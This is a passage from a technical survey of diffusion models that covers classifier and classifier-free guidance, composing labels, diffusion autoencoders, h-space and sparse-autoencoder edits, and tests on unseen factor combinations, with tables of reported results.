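Dhariwal and Nichol tested guidance on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their main measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features an image classifier extracts from generated and real images; lower values are better. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble generated ones. The table gives results for images 256 pixels wide.

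| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | None | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | None | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

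The result in the second row is unexpected, because Bayes' rule prescribes a scale of 1. The classifier gave the requested classes a probability of about 50 per cent, but the images did not look like those classes. At larger scales the probability rose to nearly 100 per cent and the images became recognisable. A scale of 1 would have been enough with perfect networks, so the failure must come from errors in the learned score, the classifier's gradient or the sampling steps. The large scale compensated for these errors but lowered recall from 0.63 to 0.44.

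### Guidance without a classifier

Small pixel changes can fool an image classifier, and following its gradient is a standard way to find them. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, therefore asked whether guidance improved FID partly because FID itself relies on a classifier. Their alternative needs only the diffusion model. During training, they gave the network each image's label but replaced it at random with an empty label, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without the label. The sampler then uses

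ε̂ = ε(xₜ) + s · (ε(xₜ, y) − ε(xₜ))

By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets estimates the classifier's gradient, up to a known factor. With real networks, it is generally not the gradient of any classifier, so sampling cannot be an adversarial attack on one. The trade-off between quality and diversity remained. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) says the method produces better images because a classifier can ignore most of its input and still predict the label, while a model of p(xₜ|y) has to account for the whole image. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a guidance scale of 1.5 lowered FID on ImageNet from 9.62 to 2.27 for DiT-XL/2, a transformer-based diffusion model.

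Classifier-free guidance is now the usual choice, though work on guidance with external gradients continues. *REPA-G* (2026), for example, guides generation towards the visual features of a reference image, and *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) gives less weight to overconfident classifier predictions.

Bradley and Nakkiran proved that, in the limit of small steps, the random sampler with guidance scale s combines a deterministic denoising step for the requested label with a small noisy step towards higher density under a sharpened distribution. The exponent of that distribution is 2s − 1, not s. This account replaces the earlier idea that guidance samples from a sharpened distribution.

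Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, model the images for one prompt as several equally wide clusters. They model the unlabelled images as a single Gaussian of the same width, centred at an equal distance from every cluster. In this model, guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from that centre by the guidance scale s. It also concentrates samples around the image that the sampler would produce from a starting noise of zero, but only up to a limit. They tested this on the image generator FLUX-Klein-9B with prompts whose images split almost evenly between two variants, such as a subject facing left or right. Zero noise often produced damaged images, so they approximated it with noise stripped of its coarse structure. As the guidance scale rose, more samples matched the variant in the image made from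 this noise, though some diversity survived even at high scales.

The guidance scale can vary across sampling steps. Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, learned a separate value for each step, aiming to sample from a sharpened version of the clean data distribution. On two image datasets, the learned scales matched or improved on the trade-offs achieved with constant scales.

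### Guiding towards two labels

A user who wants both a smile and glasses might add two guidance gradients. For labels a and b, Bayes' rule gives

∇ log p(xₜ|a, b) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(a, b|xₜ)

The last term splits into ∇ log p(a|xₜ) + ∇ log p(b|xₜ) if the labels are independent given the noisy image, and this must hold at every noise level. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFGComposer*, derive the term that simple addition otherwise omits:

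∇ log [p(a, b|xₜ) / (p(a|xₜ) · p(b|xₜ))]

They also point out that independence given the clean image is not enough. Suppose two lamps light a single pixel. Lamp A adds 1 unit of brightness and lamp B adds 2, and each is on half the time, independently of the other. The clean brightness is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each value identifies which lamps are on. Suppose that after adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the brightness is 1.5. Almost certainly, exactly one lamp is on. Each lamp still has a probability of 0.5 of being on, but the probability that both are on is 0.009, rather than the 0.25 that independence would give. Guiding the image towards having both lamps on requires a gradient of 6, towards a brightness of 3. The separate gradients are −1.9 for lamp A and 2.1 for lamp B, so their sum is only 0.2.

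If each lamp lit its own pixel, addition would be exact, because each noisy pixel would carry information about only one lamp. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) states a general condition of this kind. The changes the labels make to the score must lie in orthogonal subspaces, and the distribution without labels must factorise across those subspaces. The condition concerns the data distribution and the space in which the diffusion runs, so neatly separated activations inside the network would not satisfy it.

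Guidance can also reproduce correlations in the training data. *CoInD* (2025) explains that a model trained for classifier-free guidance learns what images with each label tend to look like in its training set. If most smiling people in the set wear glasses, guidance towards a smile will tend to add glasses too.

Shi and colleagues generate body movements to match both speech and a text description. They estimate the missing term using a third model, trained on examples that have both labels. To the combined prediction of the two single-label models, they add λ times the difference between the third model's prediction and that combined prediction. At λ = 1 the single-label predictions cancel, leaving only the third model's prediction. The correction therefore relies on paired examples, which adding gradients was supposed to avoid. Whether one model trained on several labels can handle new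 pairings is a separate question that requires tests on combinations absent from training.

### Control without a separated latent space

Guidance can control a feature that has no separate place in the model's latent space. In the one-dimensional example, the diffusion model has learned only that the data have mean 0 and variance 1. It has no code for the label, but the guided samples move towards the label because the classifier supplies all the information about it. In classifier-free guidance, the network must respond to the label, but its internal vectors could mix the label with other features in any way that gives the right prediction. A diffusion model's ability to produce smiles reliably on request is therefore no evidence that smiles have their own axis or region in its latent space.

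The control is often not localised either. In Chen and colleagues' examples, raising a constant guidance scale changed the picture's composition, style and layout as well as how closely it matched the prompt.

In *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models that follow their labels well can still mix class features with other features internally. They encoded a training photograph of an angler with a tench, a kind of fish, as a partly noisy latent vector. Changing this vector altered the angler but left the fish almost unchanged, although the model's only label was "tench". They then looked for directions that strongly changed the network's features while preserving the class, and removed them from the latent vectors of images from 20 ImageNet classes. Afterwards the network's features clustered more closely by class.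 The original features had therefore combined the class with its usual surroundings.

To learn how a diffusion model arranges features, researchers have to examine its vectors directly. They can search a trained U-Net's activations for useful directions or add a latent code designed for the purpose.

### Diffusion autoencoders

In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder together with a diffusion model that serves as its decoder. They represent each image with a compact semantic code z, which the encoder produces, and the starting noise x_T, which a deterministic sampler run in reverse can recover from the image. Together, the two allow nearly exact reconstruction.

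The semantic code enters the denoiser at many layers. *DiffSDA* (2025) gives the operation, in which h is a layer's activations:

output = z_s · (t_s · GroupNorm(h) + t_b)

GroupNorm rescales the activations to a standard range, t_s and t_b depend on the denoising step, and z_s is a linear function of the code z. The code can thus strengthen or weaken each channel throughout denoising. The survey *Diffusion Models and Representation Learning* (2024) reports that the images change only in minor ways if z stays fixed and x_T varies. Most of the visible content therefore depends on z.

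Preechakul and colleagues edited attributes of real photographs with a linear operation on the code z. This is better evidence about the latent space than guidance is, because the edit changes the code itself. It doesn't show that each factor has its own coordinate, since the sum-and-difference code also allows a clean linear edit. Good reconstruction is even weaker evidence, since x_T can supply details that z leaves out.

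Lyo, Simoncelli and Savin (2025), in *Disentangled Representations via Score-Based Variational Autoencoders*, connected such codes directly to guidance. In their model, SAMI, the encoder q(z|x) also takes the place of the classifier:

ε̂ = ε(xₜ) − √(1 − αₜ) · ∇ log q(z|xₜ)

This is the rule for classifier guidance at scale 1, with a learned code instead of a label. Training adds the KL term of a variational autoencoder. The images showed a disc that varied in position against a background that varied in brightness. The codes for different positions formed an approximately square grid. When horizontal position and background brightness varied together, the codes formed a roughly polar pattern. The code at the centre was for the image whose background was as bright as the disc, which made the disc invisible, so its position had no effect. The pattern therefore makes sense, but it gives neither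 factor a straight axis. Lyo and colleagues describe this as recovering the true factors, which is correct only if recovery doesn't require one coordinate per factor.

### Similar images, different codes

Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, trained a small diffusion autoencoder on Shapes3D with 25 random seeds. The runs ended with similar reconstruction quality but very different disentanglement scores. Some runs learned to reconstruct images well early on but ended with less disentangled codes than runs that improved more gradually on both measures. The two groups had diverged after about 576,000 of the 3 million training images. Locatello and colleagues found that disentanglement in variational autoencoders also depends heavily on the seed, so a more powerful decoder has not removed that problem.

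Rasal and colleagues suspected that the U-Net's skip connections hurt disentanglement by letting the decoder use details of the noisy image without going through the code. Removing these connections improved disentanglement but made reconstruction much worse. Their method, SteeringDRL, keeps the connections nearly closed at the start of training and lets them open as training proceeds. It also begins with less noisy images and gradually widens the range of noise levels. The table compares SteeringDRL with EncDiff, an earlier diffusion autoencoder, on Shapes3D, and gives the mean and standard deviation over ten seeds.

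| Model | DCI disentanglement | FactorVAE score | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| EncDiff | 0.828 ± 0.099 | 0.921 ± 0.093 | 0.218 ± 0.087 |
| EncDiff, different weighting of noise levels | 0.932 ± 0.077 | 0.971 ± 0.056 | 0.399 ± 0.102 |
| SteeringDRL | 0.926 ± 0.043 | 0.991 ± 0.017 | 0.353 ± 0.056 |

Reweighting the noise levels in the loss accounts for most of the improvement in the averages. The full method's main advantage here is that its results vary less between seeds. The low MIG alongside high DCI and FactorVAE scores suggests that several coordinates often carry the same factor. On MPI3D, with codes of the same size, SteeringDRL scored slightly below EncDiff on DCI (0.602 against 0.627). The division into two groups was clear only under certain conditions and disappeared in the larger baseline model.

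*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) uses flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion, and penalises overlap between the vectors that represent different factors. It reports higher disentanglement scores and better control than earlier methods. However, orthogonality alone cannot prevent information about one factor from leaking into another's vector. For example, the vectors (a, 0) and (0, a) are orthogonal, but a can be recovered exactly from either.

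### Reshaping the space in which diffusion runs

Hahm, Lee and colleagues, in *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, tried to improve the space of starting noise, a latent space that the diffusion model already has. They penalised distortion of distances and angles between the noise space and the U-Net's h-space. On face photographs, a measure of how abruptly images change along a path through the noise fell from 648 to 455, while FID worsened slightly, from 15.89 to 16.18. Smoother paths make blending easier, but a smooth path can still change age and gender together.

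The autoencoder that produces latent diffusion's compressed grid was originally trained only for faithful compression. Page, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Latent Diffusion Models via Disentangled Representation Alignment*, trained the autoencoder to produce more meaningful latent vectors. They added noise to the vectors, passed them through a small network and trained the output to match the features of a large vision model. A diffusion-type model trained on these vectors reached an FID of 1.75 on ImageNet without guidance and 1.21 with it, a much smaller gain from guidance than for DiT-XL/2.

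Page and colleagues measured what they call semantic disentanglement by training linear probes to predict attributes from the latent vectors. Higher probe accuracy correlated with better image generation. Probe accuracy shows that the attributes can be decoded, but not that they are disentangled. Representation autoencoders run diffusion directly on a vision model's features. These features capture a lot of semantic information but omit fine detail, so the reconstructed images are often visibly degraded (*Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder*, 2026).

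## Edits to the internal features of trained diffusion models

Diffusion autoencoders have a semantic code because their designers added one. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) looked for something similar inside ordinary diffusion models that others had trained, without changing the networks' weights. They chose h-space, the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck.

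### The asymmetric reverse process

Kwon and colleagues used a deterministic sampler whose steps have two parts:

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · Pₜ + Dₜ

Pₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ

Dₜ = √(1 − αₜ₋₁) · ε̂

Pₜ is the current estimate of the finished image, and Dₜ puts back the amount of noise that belongs at the next step.

An edit adds a shift Δhₜ to the bottleneck activations, which changes the predicted noise by some amount Δε. If the change enters both parts, it nearly cancels, because the sampler adds back in Dₜ most of what it removes in Pₜ. With αₜ = 0.5 and βₜ = 0.01, the first part moves by −0.711 Δε and the second by 0.704 Δε, so only −0.007 Δε remains. The asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp, therefore uses the edited prediction in the first part only:

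xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · Pₜ(ε̂(xₜ | Δhₜ)) + Dₜ(ε̂(xₜ))

The next image then moves by the full −0.711 Δε.

Kwon and colleagues concluded that a symmetric edit has a negligible effect, but their proof covers only one step. The same small coefficient multiplies the unedited prediction, and the sampler still turns noise into a picture because the steps add up. If an edit added the same Δε at every step from αₜ = 0.5 onwards, and the network did not otherwise react, the finished image would move by −Δε. Haas and colleagues obtained edits with the shift in both parts. Once they adjusted the size of the shift, the results looked very similar to those of Asyrp, which needs two network passes per step instead of one.

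To find a shift for an attribute such as a smile, Kwon and colleagues used CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into a shared space. They trained a small network to output the shift Δhₜ from the activations and the step number. The loss is low when the edit moves the image in CLIP's space in the direction from the text "face" to "smiling face", and it penalises pixel changes. Training used 1,000 images and took about 20 minutes on three graphics processors. They applied the edits only in the early steps, when the image's overall content forms.

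A shift in the internal features that was optimised for one photograph had a similar effect on others, whereas a shift in the predicted noise distorted the other images. The size of the shift set the strength of the edit. Reversing its sign also worked, although training had not covered negative values. Adding the shifts for two attributes changed both, and a single shift averaged over images and steps gave almost the same results as separate shifts.

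The evidence for these properties is mostly example images. In one study, 80 participants compared Asyrp with a method that retrains the whole model. They chose Asyrp 94.9 per cent of the time for ordinary face attributes and 63.1 per cent of the time for styles and characters absent from the training photographs. Participants judged image quality, how natural the attribute change looked, and their overall preference, none of which directly measures whether other features stayed the same.

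The three properties also do not imply localised control. A direction's effect can be the same on every face, scale with the direction's length and combine with the effects of other directions, even if the direction always adds glasses along with a smile.

### Finding directions

Haas and colleagues looked for directions without using CLIP, mainly in a diffusion model of celebrity faces. At each step, the model's bottleneck is an 8 by 8 grid with 512 channels, or 32,768 numbers.

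For their first method, they generated many random faces, recorded the activations and computed the principal components at every denoising step. The first editing direction combines the first component from each step, the second combines the second, and so on. Several of these directions changed pose, gender, age or smile. The smile was the only local change they found this way.

Haas and colleagues compared shifts along the two leading components with random shifts of the same size. The random shifts changed the faces only slightly, and larger ones quickly degraded the images. (In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, random shifts three times the size of the smile shift still gave realistic faces, with varied changes.) The comparison shows that an arbitrary shift of this size does not produce a clear edit. But in 32,768 dimensions, the projection of a random unit vector onto any given direction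 is typically only about 0.006, so a random shift barely affects pose or gender. A shift halfway between the pose and gender components would probably also change the faces more clearly than the random ones, although it would mix two features. Haas and colleagues found the components harder to interpret in models of churches and bedrooms, whose images are less uniformly aligned than the faces.

They used a second method to look for local edits in a single image. Holding the noisy image fixed, they computed the Jacobian matrix J, which describes how the predicted noise responds to small changes in the activations. Its leading right singular vector is the direction in which a small shift of fixed length changes the prediction most. Each later one has the largest effect among directions orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

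Computing the full matrix is impractical, so the method repeatedly multiplies trial vectors by JᵀJ. Suppose the effects along two such directions are 3 and 1. Each multiplication scales the vector's components along them by 9 and 1, so a trial vector (1, 1) becomes (81, 1) after two rounds and points almost exactly along the stronger direction. The resulting edits opened or closed the eyes and mouth or raised the eyebrows, and they had similar effects on other faces. A user can restrict the calculation to a region of the image. The method finds large changes in the prediction, but someone has to look at the images to name them.

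Haas and colleagues used labels to find a direction for a chosen attribute. They ran an attribute classifier on generated faces, selected those with the highest and lowest scores, and subtracted the average latent vector of the low-scoring group from that of the high-scoring group. Unlike classifier guidance, this method does not use the classifier during sampling. A smile direction in h-space became stable after a few labelled examples, while the same calculation on the starting noise needed more than 200 for a similar result. Smile information is therefore much easier to extract with a simple average from h-space than from the starting noise.

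In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a set of directions to be distinguishable. Their system picks a direction and a strength at random, then generates an image with and without a shift of that strength along that direction. A second network then predicts the direction and strength from the two images. On handwritten digits, this first produced fixed, meaningless patterns, which are easy to tell apart. To keep the edits realistic, they had to add a discriminator, a network trained to tell shifted images from unshifted ones.

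### Removing side effects by projection

If people with glasses are older on average, the labelled direction for glasses will also add age. Haas and colleagues remove the unwanted part by projection. For a glasses direction v₁ and an age direction v₂, the corrected direction is:

v = v₁ − (v₁ · v₂ / ‖v₂‖²) · v₂

Suppose h-space had two coordinates, the first controlling glasses and the second age. Let v₁ = (4, 2) and v₂ = (0, 5). Then v₁ · v₂ = 10 and ‖v₂‖² = 25, so the correction subtracts (10/25)v₂ = (0, 2) from v₁. The result is (4, 0), which adds glasses without changing age.

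In practice, the age direction comes from the same kind of sample, so it will also include some change in glasses. With v₂ = (3, 4), its dot product with the glasses direction is 20, the correction subtracts 0.8 · (3, 4) = (2.4, 3.2), and the result is (1.6, −1.2). This direction is orthogonal to v₂, but it makes people younger as it adds glasses. The size of the unwanted age change relative to the glasses change has grown from 0.5 to 0.75. A shift leaves age unchanged only if it is orthogonal to the direction in which age increases fastest, here (0, 1), which may differ from the direction used to edit age.

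Haas and colleagues tested the method on five attributes, using 100 generated faces in each of ten runs, and scored the results with CLIP. The table gives the average change in CLIP score for the intended attribute and for whichever other attribute changed most.

| Edit | Intended, before | Largest other, before | Intended, after | Largest other, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
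| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

Before projection, the directions for smile, glasses and hat each changed another attribute more than their own, but afterwards every direction changed its own attribute most. The average side effect fell from 0.36 to about 0.12, while the average intended effect fell only from 0.48 to 0.41. However, the glasses edit's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, nearly as large as its effect on glasses. Some of these changes may reflect associations in CLIP's scores, since CLIP also learned from photographs in which attributes occur together.

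### What the bottleneck leaves out

When Haas and colleagues swapped the activations of two face images in h-space, the bottleneck of the denoising network, gender and other high-level features switched between the images but the backgrounds did not. Each image kept its own starting noise and the noise added during sampling, so the information that fixed the backgrounds must have bypassed the bottleneck.

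Detail can bypass the bottleneck through the U-Net's skip connections or through the sampler, which builds each new image from the previous noisy one. The swap does not distinguish between these routes. The bottleneck has room for a good deal of detail, since it holds a sixth as many numbers (32,768) as the image has colour values, but the background does not have to pass through it.

If a smile edit leaves the background unchanged, h-space may represent smiles and backgrounds separately, or much of the background may never pass through h-space. In the second case, the background's stability is little evidence of how h-space is arranged. Stability of hairstyle or gender is better evidence, because the swap shows that h-space strongly affects features of this kind.

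Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, used this division of labour to transfer content from one image into another by combining their features during generation. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, report that Jeong and colleagues also found that simply replacing or adding bottleneck features can disrupt the network. The sizes of the bottleneck activations and the skip features are normally correlated, and a mismatch causes visible artefacts.

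### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far look for one direction at a time. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions and describes each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained such autoencoders on the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.4. At each position in the image grid, the input x is the 1,280-number update that one block of the U-Net makes to its activations. The autoencoder computes:

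z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc · (x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

The code z has 5,120 entries, or features. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps only the 10 or 20 largest. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training mainly minimises the squared difference between x and x̂. At the bottleneck, with 20 active features and a text prompt, the reconstructions explained 57 to 63 per cent of the variance, so the features do not capture a substantial part of the activity.

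Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the start, middle and end of denoising. To name the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and used other vision models to outline the objects. They labelled a feature "dog" if the overlap between its active area and the outlines of dogs exceeded half of their combined area. They then used the labelled features to predict where objects would appear in new images. At the first step, the overlap between predicted and actual areas was already about 26% of their combined area, although the model's estimate of the finished image still showed nothing recognisable. Accuracy rose until about the middle of denoising and then levelled off.

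This shows only that layout can be decoded. To test whether the features could also control the image, the researchers tried to confine an object to one quarter of it by adding the object's feature directions there and subtracting them elsewhere. For style, they added one direction, such as that of a "cartoon" feature, at every position. An object edit succeeded if the object's centre lay in the requested quarter, which would happen by chance 25 per cent of the time. A style edit succeeded if the image's CLIP similarity to the target concept rose at all.

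| Stage of denoising | Object edits that succeeded | Style edits that succeeded | Average rise in similarity | Perceptual change from style edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Early in denoising, spatial edits could move objects, but style edits mostly rearranged the scene without giving it the requested style. In the middle of denoising, style edits changed the style and kept the composition, but it was usually too late to move an object. In one example, an attempt to place a book in the top left corner turned a teacup there into a book and left the scene's large book where it was. At the end, both kinds of edit changed only small details.

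Object positions are thus easiest to decode when the edits can no longer change them. The stages are not fully comparable, because Tinaz and colleagues used a strength setting of 4,000 for early object edits but 400 in the middle stage and 1,000 in the final one. They expect that tuning would improve the results. The criterion for style is also lenient, since an arbitrary change might raise the similarity about half the time, so 78 per cent of the final-stage edits could meet it while hardly altering the images.

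They suspect that the early object edits had to be so strong because information bypassed the bottleneck through the skip connections. Information can also bypass the edit through classifier-free guidance, which also uses a prediction made without the prompt, and they left that prediction unedited.

Style is another example of separation without equal control. In a latent diffusion model, *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) found that the h-space activations of works by different artists formed well-separated clusters at every noise level it examined. However, the features in Tinaz and colleagues' experiments steered style well only in the middle of denoising. The two studies used different methods, but their results show why separate clusters at a given step are not enough to predict that an edit at that step will work.

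### Aligning features with named concepts

A feature that becomes active on smiling mouths may also respond to raised cheeks or a particular lighting. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, therefore added supervision. They first trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on the bottleneck activations of a face model. For each concept, they then trained a linear map that turns the features into a shift:

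Δh = W · z + b

The training loss combines CLIP and pixel changes, much as in Kwon and colleagues' work. A concept is tested by choosing the feature with the largest weights in W and adding only that feature's contribution to the shift, at a chosen strength.

Tinaz and colleagues added the autoencoder's own feature directions. In CASL, the sparse feature determines how strongly the edit acts on each part of the image, but the edit's direction comes from W, which was trained to produce the concept. A good CASL edit therefore doesn't show that the feature's own direction has the same effect.

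He and colleagues measured side effects by scoring images with an attribute classifier before and after each edit. They divided the average change in the target attribute's score by the average change in the other attributes' scores. They also measured how closely a face recognition system matched the edited face to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Encoding and regenerating a face without editing it gave a match of 0.94. The test used 32 images per attribute.

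| Attribute | Ratio, Asyrp | Ratio, CASL | Identity match, Asyrp | Identity match, CASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.20 | 4.47 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Big nose | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Young | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Beard | 1.74 | 2.16 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Blond hair | 1.17 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

A ratio of 1.06 means that an edit for a bigger nose changed the average unrelated attribute almost as much as the nose. Smile edits did much better on this measure, but even with CASL the identity match fell well below that of an unedited face. The ratio also ignores the direction of the change, so an edit that removed a smile could score as well as one that added it. The ratio varied a lot between images. If we treat the two methods' scores as independent samples, CASL's advantage over Asyrp on this ratio is more than twice its standard error only for smiling. CASL's gains in identity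 match are larger and more consistent.

Using more features made it easier to decode a concept but harder to edit it cleanly. A linear classifier detected smiling with 67.1 per cent accuracy from the top feature alone, where chance is 50 per cent, and with 99.3 per cent accuracy from the top 16. But when He and colleagues edited several features at once, the ratio fell, and it fell further as the edits became stronger. The additional features evidently carry information about other things as well as smiling. A classifier can allow for that, but editing the features also changes those other things in the image.

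Stronger Asyrp edits have similar problems. As He and colleagues scaled Asyrp's smile direction from −2 to 2, the smile grew, but identity, hairstyle and gender changed too. They report that large edits of this kind can also alter the background or lighting. Scaling a direction scales all of its effects, so unwanted changes too small to notice at first can become obvious as the edit gets stronger.

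### Curved paths and abrupt jumps

Sun and colleagues attribute part of the damage from strong edits to moving in straight lines. Adding a shift λΔh changes the squared length of the activation vector to:

‖h + λΔh‖² = ‖h‖² + 2λ(h · Δh) + λ²‖Δh‖²

Even a shift at right angles to h makes the vector longer. For example, adding (0, 5) to (10, 0) gives a vector of length 11.2, which no longer matches the skip features. Their method rotates the vector instead. With p the unit vector along h and e a unit vector at right angles to it, the edited vector is:

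‖h‖ · (cos θ · p + sin θ · e)

A rotation of 0.5 radians takes (10, 0) to about (8.8, 4.8), whose length is still 10.

Because keeping the length fixed does not determine the direction of rotation, Sun and colleagues find a direction for each feature using StyleGAN, an older image generator in which single channels often control recognisable features. For each photograph, they use StyleGAN to make an unedited copy and a copy with one channel changed. They add the same noise to all three images and record the diffusion model's bottleneck activations. The rotation from the unedited copy's activations to the edited copy's gives the feature's direction. Comparing the edited copy with the photograph would mix the edit with StyleGAN's copying errors. A geometric correction then moves the direction to the photograph's position on the sphere without changing its length.

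A network called the Navigator learns to predict this direction from the StyleGAN change, the denoising step and the photograph's activations. During editing, the method runs an unedited copy of the denoising process and computes each direction from that copy, so that errors do not accumulate.

On face photographs, FID fell from 53.9 with Asyrp to 26.8, and a measure of changes outside the intended region fell from 0.18 to 0.08. On car photographs, the measure of outside changes fell from 0.19 to 0.06. These figures are for the whole system, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from the rotation. They also do not show that h-space has an axis for each feature, because StyleGAN supplies the separation between features and the Navigator translates each feature into a direction that depends on the image and the step.

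Liang, Chen and Lai (2026), in *Geometric Decoupling*, measured how quickly such directions change from place to place. They worked with the starting noise z and looked for the direction V(z) in which a small change alters the output most. Their measure of curvature is the average of

‖V(z) − V(z′)‖ / ‖z − z′‖

over nearby points z′. A high value means that the most influential direction turns quickly, so a direction computed at one point soon stops being the most influential one.

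In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between curvature and how much fine detail changed along V was 0.41 for ordinary prompts, but only 0.08 for prompts such as a melting chair or a fish with legs. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that curvature no longer encodes detail for the unusual prompts. In example images, curvature was concentrated where the prompt conflicted with the object's usual appearance, such as the beak of a chicken with teeth.

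They also moved between two starting noises in 20 even steps and measured how far the final latent grid moved at each step. With ordinary prompts, the average movement was 0.259 and the largest on each path averaged 0.530, so even small, regular changes to the noise can produce uneven changes in the result. Unusual prompts made the whole path 18 per cent longer, but the largest movement grew by only 7 per cent and was larger than with the ordinary prompt in just 57 per cent of pairs. Unusual prompts therefore seem to make the whole path rougher more than they add isolated jumps. A large distance between latent grids may or may not correspond to a change of meaning.

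### Diffusion transformers

Liang and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, which use transformers in place of a U-Net. A standard diffusion transformer processes the image as a sequence of patches without shrinking it to a bottleneck, so it has no direct counterpart to h-space. A researcher must choose which layer to edit, and the division between bottleneck and skip connections in Haas and colleagues' swap test does not apply.

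Liang and colleagues showed that uneven paths also occur in these newer models. In FLUX.1, as in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between curvature and detail was 40 per cent lower for unusual prompts. But they varied the starting noise, so their results do not show whether a direction inside a transformer can change a smile without changing the person's identity.

Tinaz and colleagues expect transformers to learn similar concepts, because they think the concepts come mainly from the denoising objective rather than the architecture. They also expect edits to leak less without the U-Net's skip connections. Their experiments tested neither prediction. According to He and colleagues, an earlier sparse autoencoder for diffusion transformers that takes account of the denoising step (Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates features better and supports classification, but its features remain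 mixed with visual and time-related factors and give only limited control over image content.

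## Tests on combinations absent from training

To test whether a model can compose features, researchers withhold some combinations of factor values from training but keep every individual value. The training set might contain squares on the left of the image and other shapes everywhere, but no squares on the right. The model must then produce a square on the right. Disentanglement scores and successful edits cannot replace this test, because a decoder can add a smile or glasses correctly but fail to add both.

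### Small and large gaps

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, compared three kinds of gap in the training data of variational autoencoders. For dSprites, they were:

| Test | Missing from the training set |
|---|---|
| Recombination to element | Small ellipses at the bottom right, within one range of rotations |
| Recombination to range | All squares in the right half of the image |
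| Extrapolation | Every shape in the right half of the image |

The first gap removes only one of the 243 combinations formed by dividing each of the five factors into three bins. The second removes a sixth of all the images. The third tests positions that are absent from training, so it is not a test of composition.

The models were ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs, and the reported results are from the most disentangled of three runs for each setting. Every model could reconstruct the missing ellipses, and none could reconstruct the missing squares. The disentanglement score did not affect whether a model succeeded, but it did affect the kind of error. Entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones drew a different shape that the training set contained at that position. The results on Shapes3D were similar.

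None of these models was perfectly disentangled, so Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder without an encoder and gave it the true factor values as input. Its average error on the unseen images was lower, but it still failed to draw the missing combinations.

Success on the first test is weak evidence of composition. The training set contains nearly identical ellipses, slightly larger or at a slightly different angle, so a model can succeed by imitating its nearest examples. The same doubt applies to any report of composition that does not specify how many combinations were missing from training.

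Mahon and colleagues, however, found that less entangled codes went with better classification of unseen pairs of shape and size, although classification only requires recognising the factors, not generating images of them as these decoders had to. Entangled models in the study by Träuble and colleagues reconstructed unseen pairings of size and viewing angle, so separate axes are not strictly necessary for this kind of generalisation either.

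### Encoders fail too

An autoencoder has to encode an unseen image before it can decode it, so either half could be at fault. Montero, Bowers and colleagues, in *Lost in Latent Space*, examined the two halves separately in 2022. To get highly disentangled models, they used a task with two input images and an instruction such as "take the shape from the second image". The network encodes both images and combines the vectors coordinate by coordinate:

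z = z₁ · (1 − c) + z₂ · c

Here c is close to 1 for the coordinates of the requested factor and close to 0 for the rest. This rewards a code in which each factor has its own coordinates. Typical models reached alignment scores above 0.95.

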